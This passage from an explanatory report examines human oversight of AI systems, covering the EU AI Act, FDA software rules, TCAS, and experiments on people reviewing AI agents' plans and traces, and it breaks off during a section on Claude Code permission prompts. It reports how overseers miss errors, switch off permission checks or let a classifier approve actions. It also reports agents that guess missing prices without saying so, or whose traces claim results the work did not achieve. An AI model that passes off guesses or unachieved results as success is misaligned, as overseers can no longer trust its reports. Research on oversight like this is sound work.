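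Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that after the strike the software company Palantir changed the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to manage targets, so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This second review might have saved the school if it included a recent satellite image, which would have shown the wall. Rereading the same old database would not have helped, because it listed the building as part of a naval base.

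## Civil rules that say how much a person must check

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement without specifying what the person has to know or do. Some civil rules are more specific, but they differ in how much checking they require. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to understand and overrule certain AI systems. US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can review the reasons for its advice. Airline pilots must follow a collision avoidance system's instructions immediately, without checking them first.

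The collision avoidance system is conventional automation that follows rules engineers wrote, and it doesn't learn from data as a language model does. It is still a useful comparison because it shows what has to happen beforehand if the person at the controls isn't going to check.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | US clinical software rule | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | People chosen by the organisation using the system | The clinician | Engineers and aviation authorities, before the system enters service |
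| What the person must be able to see | The system's limits, what its output means, and how to override or stop it | The basis of the recommendation, including missing patient data | The manoeuvre to fly |
| Time assumed | None stated | Enough to review the basis | About five seconds to start responding |
| Must anyone measure whether the check works? | Article 14 names no test | Developers may need usability tests "in some cases" | Yes, in simulations of the system with an assumed pilot response |

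### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and public administration. It mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
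- stay aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The organisation using the system (the deployer) then has to choose the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to have competence, training, authority and support. Including authority is sensible, because an overseer needs permission to use the stop button.

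If the software proposing nitrofurantoin for the urinary infection were a high-risk system, Article 14 would require that the doctor be able to learn its weaknesses and reject its plan. It wouldn't require her to ask about fever, form her own opinion first or spend a minimum time on the case, so the AI-first and human-first workflows could both comply.

The passage on automation bias is also weaker than it may sound. It requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Training in AI didn't protect the doctors in Lahore from flawed recommendations.

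The EU has relaxed a more general duty to train staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, still requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Its stated reasons are that a strict duty wouldn't suit every organisation and would burden small ones in particular.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14 therefore describes what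 European overseers will need to be able to do, and there is no record yet of how well it works.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. *Recital 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies this rule by the serious consequences a wrong match can have for the person identified.

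How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. Suppose 100 of the matches a system proposes are wrong, and each checker confirms 20% of the wrong matches they review. One checker would let 20 wrong matches through. Adding a second checker whose errors are independent of the first's would reduce that to 4, but adding one who simply agrees with the first would leave it at 20.

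Making the two checkers independent also reduces the number of right matches that both confirm, from 855 to 812. If the software is looking for a missing child, losing those 43 matches may matter more than avoiding the 16 false ones.

The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. The recital allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It also says the requirement shouldn't cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. A log can show that two people clicked "confirm", but not that the second would have confirmed the match without knowing the first's answer. Both people start from the match the software proposed, so this is an AI-first workflow with two reviewers. Since the software picks faces that look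 alike, its mistakes may well be the ones people are most likely to miss.

The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained. The recital refers to the "specificities" of these areas but doesn't explain them. Speed is one plausible reason for the exception, since a police officer watching a suspect board a train may not have time to find a colleague.

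Police who use software to search for a suspect in recordings made earlier still generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They also can't base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the software's output. They therefore can't arrest someone on the match alone, but the rule sets no standard for the other evidence.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

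US law uses the possibility of human review to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product at all. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
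3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance on how it interprets these criteria is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the current guidance as final, but the guidance mostly gives recommendations, which developers don't have to follow.

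Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, lists what the clinician should be able to see under the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should describe the intended patients, the information the software needs, how it works, the data behind it and how well it did in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected, such as a missing temperature in the urinary infection case.

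This divides the checking sensibly. The doctor can study the software's general strengths and weaknesses once, and then check only the facts of each case. If she spends 30 minutes reading about the software and uses it for 500 patients, the reading takes less than four seconds per patient. But she has to remember what she read, and read about the software again when the developer changes it.

The FDA has also relaxed its policy on software that makes a single recommendation. It says a specific output or directive fails the third criterion, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But a doctor who sees only one recommendation can't tell whether the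 software compared it with any alternatives, so she has to think of an alternative herself.

The first criterion sometimes conflicts with the reasoning behind the fourth. A radiologist can check an AI's reading of an X-ray by looking at the same X-ray, which is about as independent as a review can be. But the law always treats software that analyses an X-ray as a device because of the kind of data it uses, however easily she can check its reading.

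### Decisions too urgent to review

In its guidance, the FDA considers software that supports a critical, time-sensitive decision to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations for the same reason. The timed experiments with alien puzzles and tissue images broadly support this.

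Software for urgent decisions is allowed, but it remains a medical device, so the FDA can require evidence about it before hospitals use it. When clinicians have less time, more of the responsibility for checking falls on the developer and the regulator.

The FDA gives no number of minutes or hours that makes a decision time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 6 January version, points out that this question was already open in the 2022 guidance. That version moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach. The later version's examples give some idea of where the line runs:

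| Not the focus of FDA oversight | Device that the FDA continues to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicting that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

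In these examples, urgency depends on the medical decision, but a doctor can also be short of time because her waiting room is full. The urinary infection can usually wait an hour, so software that recommends an antibiotic for it wouldn't count as time-critical. A doctor with four minutes for the whole visit may still be unable to review the software's reasons. A hospital could create this problem after buying the software by giving its doctors more patients, and the developer's claim that there is time for review would still be technically true.

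The fourth criterion also depends on what the software is meant to do. A developer can give doctors everything they need for an independent review, and the doctors can still sign whatever appears on the screen. According to the guidance, developers "may need" to test usability in some cases to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Such testing could show that doctors can find and understand the reasons for a recommendation, but it would have to include bad recommendations to show whether doctors notice them.

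### Opposite consequences of keeping a person involved

A genuine opportunity for review can take software out of device regulation in the US, but it can't take a system out of the high-risk category in the EU. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), say human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for or where people use it, and that a high-risk system must have human oversight anyway.

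The American rule gives developers a good reason to show how their software works, because doing so can save them the cost of device regulation. It also gives them a reason to overstate how much doctors will check. If a program is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors accept half of its wrong recommendations, 5% of patients get a wrong plan. A regulator who assumes that doctors catch every mistake would expect no wrong plans.

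The European rule avoids this error because it requires human oversight in addition to the Act's other safeguards. Oversight addresses the risks that remain after the requirements on accuracy, data and record-keeping. The disadvantage is that a company gains no legal relief from making its system unusually easy to check, though it may still do so if customers want it.

### Pilots who have to obey first

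The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, warns airline pilots when another aircraft is dangerously close. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio units that report identity and altitude, and estimates how soon each one will be closest. TCAS first alerts the crew to look out for traffic. If the danger continues, it issues an instruction called a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

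The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, require pilots to follow a resolution advisory from TCAS immediately. The system's designers assume the pilot will start the manoeuvre within about five seconds. The crew doesn't have time to check the advisory first. At a typical climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft gains 25 feet a second, so ten seconds of checking would reduce the height gained by about 250 feet. TCAS is designed to produce a vertical gap of only a few hundred feet.

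Pilots also have to obey TCAS because its instructions to the two aircraft form one plan. Either aircraft could safely climb, as long as the other doesn't. Two people who read an X-ray independently can catch each other's mistakes, but a pilot who independently decides to descend, even for a good reason, could fly into the aircraft that TCAS has told to descend.

Because the crew can't do much checking, most of it happens before the system enters service. Engineers run the software through very large numbers of simulated encounters and compare how often aircraft come dangerously close with and without it. If that happens in 100 encounters without the system and 10 with it, the system has removed 90% of the risk. Aviation authorities set standards for the software, approve equipment that meets them, and require airlines to train pilots to respond. The results depend on pilots responding as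 the simulations assume, but airlines can use recorded flight data to check whether and how quickly pilots responded.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working two screens alone at night, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

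About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the Tupolev kept descending. The controller didn't know about either TCAS instruction. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

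The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the same source. If both had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended while the cargo plane stayed level.

German investigators found in 2004 that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to say the crew simply ignored a clear rule. The Tupolev's operating manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb.

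In 2003, ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the crew says the conflict is over. A later version of the software also better detects when the other aircraft isn't doing what it should, and can reverse its own instruction in response.

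A pilot shouldn't, however, follow the advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in wind) or the ground ahead take priority over it. US guidance has also allowed a crew to depart from the advisory if it has definitely seen the aircraft that triggered it and can keep clear. That exception needs care because at night a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

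These rules are a good model for systems that do one narrow task, with a measurable result and too little time for a person to intervene, but a poor one for an AI-proposed treatment or battle plan. TCAS chooses among a few vertical manoeuvres using a few measurements, so engineers can test a large share of the situations it will meet. Nobody can simulate patients or enemies nearly as well. The finding that people need to know in advance whose instruction to follow also applies to these plans. If a hospital's software might recommend one drug and a senior doctor another, the hospital should decide before an emergency which of them the nurse follows.

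AI in the cockpit may be subject to both the AI Act's approach to human oversight and aviation's. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. An overseer's freedom to disregard the output "in any particular situation" is hard to reconcile with a duty to obey it within seconds. But Article 14 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Commission must respect the special features of aviation, so the rules can probably accommodate both.

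### Requiring oversight without testing it

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", but doesn't define how many errors an effective overseer catches. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct wrong outputs.

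A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation can pass it with oversight that doesn't work. The Lahore doctors, for example, would have passed an item on training. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards. They suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment if the result isn't clear. But an overseer who misses most errors can still clearly pass a checklist, so the size of the possible harm would be a better reason to run an experiment.

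It is hard to test human oversight by experiment. If an overseer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If she catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. A hospital that waits for errors to occur naturally needs 10,000 cases to see 200 of them if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and somebody has to establish the right answer in each case. Langer and colleagues add that a result from one setting may not hold in another, that it's unclear how often to repeat the test after software or staff changes, and that some failures, such as unfairness, have no agreed definition to test against.

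Oversight may also get harder as AI improves. A forum essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that accuracy creates trust and that trust makes people less likely to notice failures. An overseer who reviews 50 cases a day sees five errors a day if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only one every ten working days if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. The essay says Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. That is too harsh on the present text, which names automation bias, but the essay is right that the article offers little remedy beyond awareness.

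Regulators have reasons for not being more specific. Under Article 14, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and no single procedure would suit a credit check, a surgical robot and a face match. Langer and colleagues similarly argue that overseers may need hours of sustained attention for an autonomous vehicle but training in ethical reasoning for hiring decisions. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The FDA lets developers use methods other than those it recommends, provided the clinician can still review the basis for the software's advice. It also warns that too much information can hinder the clinician.

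These are good reasons not to prescribe one method of checking, but they don't rule out measuring the result. A law could let a hospital choose its workflow and still require evidence that its doctors catch a reasonable share of serious errors. Small organisations would struggle to produce that evidence alone, so it would make more sense for the provider to run the main test across several customers. A clinic could then run a smaller test to see whether its own staff perform much worse.

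Europe has some time to work this out because the Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules, citing delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. It also says the Commission should ensure that support for complying with the rules is ready in time. According to Langer and colleagues, standards bodies were still working on human oversight in 2025.

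## People approving and correcting the plans of AI agents

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, but they still have to decide when to check it. That decision is harder with an AI agent, software in which a language model carries out a task by operating other programs. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a person can check its plan beforehand, each step as it happens, or the result at the end. In experiments so far, letting people edit the plan has improved some plans and made others worse. Checking partway through saves time, but people still miss many of the agent's errors.

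### How an agent turns a plan into actions

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The language model receives the request with a list of tools (functions such as "log in" or "buy currency") and writes a numbered plan. For each step, it then names a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the currency and the amount. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model can use in the next step.

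If a customer reviews the agent's plan before the first step, she can reject it before any money moves, but she sees only what the agent intends to do. If she approves each action, she sees the actual amounts but has to respond many times. If she checks only the final result, the money has already moved. According to *When Should Users Check?*, most agents run from start to finish without asking whether the work so far is right. Some pause when they can't continue, for example because they need a password.

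### Six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people online to test approval before and during an agent's work. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, to handle six tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so nobody could lose money. The agent's plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

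Some people could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while others had to use it as it was. In both cases, some could also review each action before it ran and approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. This made four groups of about 60 people. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was right.

| What people could do | Average plan quality | Right results |
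|---|---|---|
| Neither edit nor review | 3.8 | 54% |
| Review each action | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Edit the plan and review each action | 3.7 | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in results were not. The harm from editing may be a little larger than the table shows, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

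### A plan that editing improved and one that it damaged

The currency request was one of the six tasks. The agent's plan covered both transactions, but it put them in the same numbered step:

| Agent's plan | Corrected plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Log in | 1. Log in |
| 2. Conduct the transactions: buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | 2. Buy 10,000 euros |
| | 3. Sell 5,000 dollars |

This agent performs only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Splitting the step fixes the problem. The task always failed with the original plan. Among people who could edit the plan, it succeeded 10% of the time, or 13% if they could also review each action. Most people therefore missed the flaw, although the tutorial had explained the one-action limit. Those who could only review actions had no way to add the sale, even if they noticed it was missing.

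Editing made the plan for setting alarms worse. The task was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, cancel Thursday's, and set a new one for Thursday at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan correctly listed these three steps, and without any human involvement the agent got the right result 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan but not review the actions, the plan's average quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and the success rate fell to 75%.

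In an invented example of such damage, someone merges the last two steps into "move Thursday's alarm to 8:00 in the evening". The merged step looks tidier and a person would understand it, but the agent would either only cancel the old alarm or only set the new one.

When the agent ran without review, editing the plan raised the success rate by 10 points on the currency task, where the plan was flawed, and lowered it by 20 on the alarm task, where the plan was already right. If all plans were like one or the other, editing would raise the overall success rate only if more than two-thirds of them were flawed. Two tasks are far too few to establish that threshold, but the same reasoning applies to any editing tool. As planners improve, a larger share of edits will be to plans that were already right.

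### Trusting good and bad plans equally

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the three flawed ones, the same average as for the three sound ones. The plans may have been convincing because they were orderly and covered most of the request. One participant mostly didn't change them because "they looked fine".

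This measure is somewhat unfair to the participants, though. The researchers counted trust in a plan as misplaced if they had rated the plan below full marks, but the flawed credit card plan still produced the right result 78% of the time without human help. The Japan trip plan had full marks and succeeded only 6% of the time. Someone who trusted the first and doubted the second would have predicted the results well but been marked wrong on both. The currency plan is better evidence, because it never worked as written and 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

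People who could edit the plans were less confident in them than people who couldn't, but no better at telling which ones to trust. Editing also increased their mental effort and frustration. It may have shown them that planning was difficult, but not where the mistakes were.

### What people caught during the work

The plan for the trip to Japan sensibly told the agent to generate several itineraries and select one, but the task failed because the agent tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request. Having people review each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, the clearest benefit of review in the study. Still, more than three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the choice ended up with a wrong result.

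He et al. conclude that human involvement helps more consistently during execution than during planning, but the evidence for this is limited. Across all six tasks, reviewing actions made almost no difference to people who couldn't edit the plan (53% against 54%). It made more difference to those who could (56% against 47%), perhaps because they caught some of the damage from their own edits, or perhaps by chance.

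### Explanations and second drafts

An AI might help people who struggle to judge or edit a plan by explaining or rewriting it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of help with 30 people in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. Each person judged two plans from each of four planners for a robot that moves balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional search program that was always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of their plans to be wrong.

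| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 1.76 | not significantly different from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with revision | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Explanations significantly improved people's judgements, but the researchers wrote them by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right, for example that it was wrong because the robot had forgotten a ball. People read this before deciding whether to accept the plan, whereas with GPT-4o alone they decided without being told. The gain therefore mostly shows that people judge a plan better when they are told whether it is right. Even then they misjudged 12% of the plans. A language model's own explanation might be wrong, and the study can't show how people would cope with that.

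With revision, people chose the line where the rewriting should begin, and GPT-4o replaced the rest of the plan. Their trust was higher than with GPT-4o alone and their judgements were slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues reasonably warn that a planner could gain trust this way without planning any better, since the same model writes both drafts. However, the comparison of trust was uneven, because people using GPT-4o alone had just learned whether its plan was right, which would have lowered their trust half the time, while those who asked for a revision apparently just saw a new plan.

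### The time cost of each check

Even a person who can catch errors during the work may not want to approve every action. Liang calculated the interval between checks from how much risk a person would tolerate. *When Should Users Check?* instead looks for the intervals that minimize total time.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. People usually went through the cycle of looking at the result (confirmation), finding the first mistake (diagnosis), telling the agent how to fix it (correction) and waiting while it repeated the work from there (redoing). They reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 trials and correction in 33.

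The model assigns a time to each part. In the simplest version, all steps are alike and each has probability *a* of being right. Confirmation takes *c* seconds, diagnosis takes *d* seconds for each step inspected, correction takes *f* seconds, and redoing work takes *r* seconds per step. Once a step goes wrong, all later work is also wrong until somebody fixes the error.

Let *V*(*n*) be the expected time that checking and repairs will take when *n* steps remain after the last confirmed one. If the person next checks after *L* steps, then

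*V*(*n*) = *c* + *a*ᴸ*V*(*n* − *L*) + Σ *a*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *a*)[*md* + *f* + (*L* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*n* − *m* + 1)],

where the sum runs over *m* from 1 to *L*. The first term is the check itself. The second covers the case where all *L* steps are right, and the person moves on with *n* − *L* steps left. In the sum, *m* is the position of the first wrong step. The person inspects *m* steps to find it and corrects it, the agent repeats everything from that step to the check, and the confirmed part of the task now ends just before step *m*. A computer can work backwards from the end of the task and choose the *L* that makes *V*(*n*) smallest at each point.

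### A task with ten steps

One example is a ten-step task with *a* = 0.9, *c* = 10, *d* = 3 and *r* = 10, the times that the paper uses in its image-editing simulation. The agent's first attempt takes 100 seconds on any schedule, and every error needs one correction no matter when the person finds it, so both times can be left out of the comparison.

Suppose she checks after four steps. There is a 66% chance that all four are right, and she has spent 10 seconds. There is a 9% chance that the first error is in step 2, in which case she spends 6 seconds inspecting two steps and the agent spends 30 seconds repeating steps 2 to 4. Only step 1 counts as confirmed, so nine steps remain.

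If she checks every step, she and the agent spend an expected 126 seconds on checking and repairs, 111 of them on confirmations. If she checks only at the end, the total is 96 seconds, 61 of them spent redoing work. The best schedule is to check after steps 4, 7 and 10, which takes 71 seconds. The exact positions matter little, since checking after steps 5 and 10 takes only about a second longer.

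| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right | Best times to check | Seconds, best schedule | Seconds, only at the end | Seconds, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | after steps 3, 6, 8 and 10 | 120 | 197 | 158 |
| 90% | 35% | after steps 4, 7 and 10 | 71 | 96 | 126 |
| 95% | 60% | after steps 5 and 10 | 45 | 52 | 112 |
| 99% | 90% | at the end | 18 | 18 | 102 |

A shortcut gives nearly the same answers. Checking every *L* steps costs *c*/*L* seconds per step. Errors occur at a rate of 1 − *a* per step, and since a typical error lies about halfway through the interval, finding and redoing it costs roughly (*d* + *r*)*L*/2. The sum is smallest when

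*L* ≈ √(2*c* / ((1 − *a*)(*d* + *r*))).

For the 90% agent, this gives a best interval of 3.9 steps between checks. Because of the square root, the error rate has to fall to a quarter of its original value before the best interval doubles. An agent that makes half as many mistakes needs only about 30% fewer checks.

In the paper's simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule likewise had a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when accuracy was 99%. When some steps were less reliable than others, the checks clustered around the less reliable ones.

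### The test against checking at the end

The researchers then compared the model's schedules of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The simulations used errors that real agents had made. With intermediate checks, people finished in an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5% less time, and 39 of the 48 preferred having these checks.

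The saving depended on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

The average saving is probably higher than people would see in everyday use, because every run in the test contained a planted error. At the accuracies the researchers assumed for their agents, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and an intermediate check would only add time to those. Real runs can also contain several errors, which would favour checking earlier. The test had no group that checked at regular intervals, so it is stronger evidence for having some intermediate checks than for calculating where to put them.

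The model also assumes that a person who checks always finds the error, but when the researchers watched people supervise real agents, they didn't always find it. In two hotel-booking trials, people didn't recognise a mistake, partly because it was unclear whether choosing a slightly more expensive hotel in a better location was wrong. In three trials of the cooking game, they saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. Under the model's rules, an error that a person misses during a check counts as confirmed, and nobody looks for it again.

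Finally, the model counts only time. It has no term for the loss from a flaw that goes through, *S* in the break-even formula, so a wrong payment counts the same as a badly cropped photograph if both take ten seconds to redo. The researchers suggest requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is. For a payment or a file deletion, that rule should take priority over the calculated schedule.

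### Small errors in long records

To find an error at any of these checks, a person has to read the trace, the record of what the agent did. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three tasks at once, as people might at work, and could edit plans, take over the browser and inspect screenshots.

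One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Collecting recipes for tuna appetisers went wrong in five of ten attempts, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled far enough down the page. Ordering a pizza went wrong in only one of nine attempts, when the trace showed three items going into the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

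People missed these errors partly because the traces were long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and went back to the trace only if something seemed odd, so they could miss a guessed price that looked real. Some noticed a warning sign but didn't act on it. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

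It was also unclear what would count as a right answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed this wanted to use different ones, such as the average or the weekend price. One of the three also accepted five of the six tuna recipes as "probably good enough". An automatic test couldn't have settled these questions, because they depended on what the person wanted.

### Three ways to show what the agent did

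In the second study, 12 people used three shorter displays to judge answers the agent had already produced. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a written answer with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement it met.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
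|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Answer with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the ticket page but not that it guessed the price. Participants did better with the specification, and they particularly liked its list of assumptions. However, each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants also took longer with the specification, and they went back to the original trace more often because they could no longer see how the agent had reached its answer.

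The researchers also made these displays by hand, ticking a requirement whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met it. A tick was therefore only the agent's own report of success, and someone who treated it as proof would have made the same mistake as the participant with the pizza.

The third study compared the existing display with the interface mentioned earlier, which the researchers had built around the specification, with more context about the agent's steps. The interface helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but not meaningfully more accurately. The gain in accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, and with only 12 people in the study, the true effect could be a modest gain or a modest loss.

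When people missed an error, the new interface also raised their confidence in the agent by 0.85 standard deviations. A company that measured only speed and user confidence would therefore consider the interface a clear success.

### Errors that no plan contains

A person reading the plan can catch a missing step, steps in the wrong order, or two actions combined into one, but sometimes only if she knows how the tools work. The credit card plan in He and colleagues' study lacked a step to look up the full card number, because the customer had given only the last five digits. Someone who didn't know that the payment tool needs the whole number would see nothing wrong with the plan.

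Other errors arise only once the agent starts working. In the same study, people and the agent began 717 tasks with a plan that had full marks, and about a third still ended in a wrong result. In 49% of those failures, the agent chose the right tools but gave at least one of them a wrong input. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a usable action at some step. A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes, but some information is unavailable during planning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a request for permission may appear only after the agent has formed its plan, and that a tool's state may become visible only after the agent has used the tool successfully.

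The two kinds of check can support each other. When a person approves the aquarium plan, she can't know that the child's price will be missing, but she can add an instruction to stop and ask if any price isn't on the official site. She can also specify which day's price to use and whether the family lives in Washington State, since residents pay less. Nobody tested such instructions in these experiments, and the agent might not follow them. But they would at least direct her attention to the few moments when the answer depends on something neither she nor the agent could have known beforehand.

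## Programmers approving a coding agent's commands

A programmer who uses a coding agent may have to approve its plan and then dozens of its commands in a day. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a particular action. In its own test, people refused just 14% of dangerous commands. The test is good evidence that people usually miss such commands, which the 3% rejection rate alone doesn't show.

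### A plan first, then one command at a time

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to add a password-reset page to a website. The agent can first present a plan, such as creating the page, writing the email with the reset link, and testing both. The programmer approves the plan or sends it back. Once work starts, the agent may also ask for permission before running an individual command, such as one that runs the tests.

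A programmer can use the plan to judge whether the agent has understood what she wants. At the permission prompt, she decides whether one action is safe to run on her computer now.

By default, Claude Code originally needed the user's approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that new sessions on several subscription plans switched on 14 August to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier decides which actions may run and the user sees few prompts.

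The approval rate covers only the prompts that people saw, and many users had turned prompts off for at least some commands. By June 2026, nearly half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

### What a high approval rate can show

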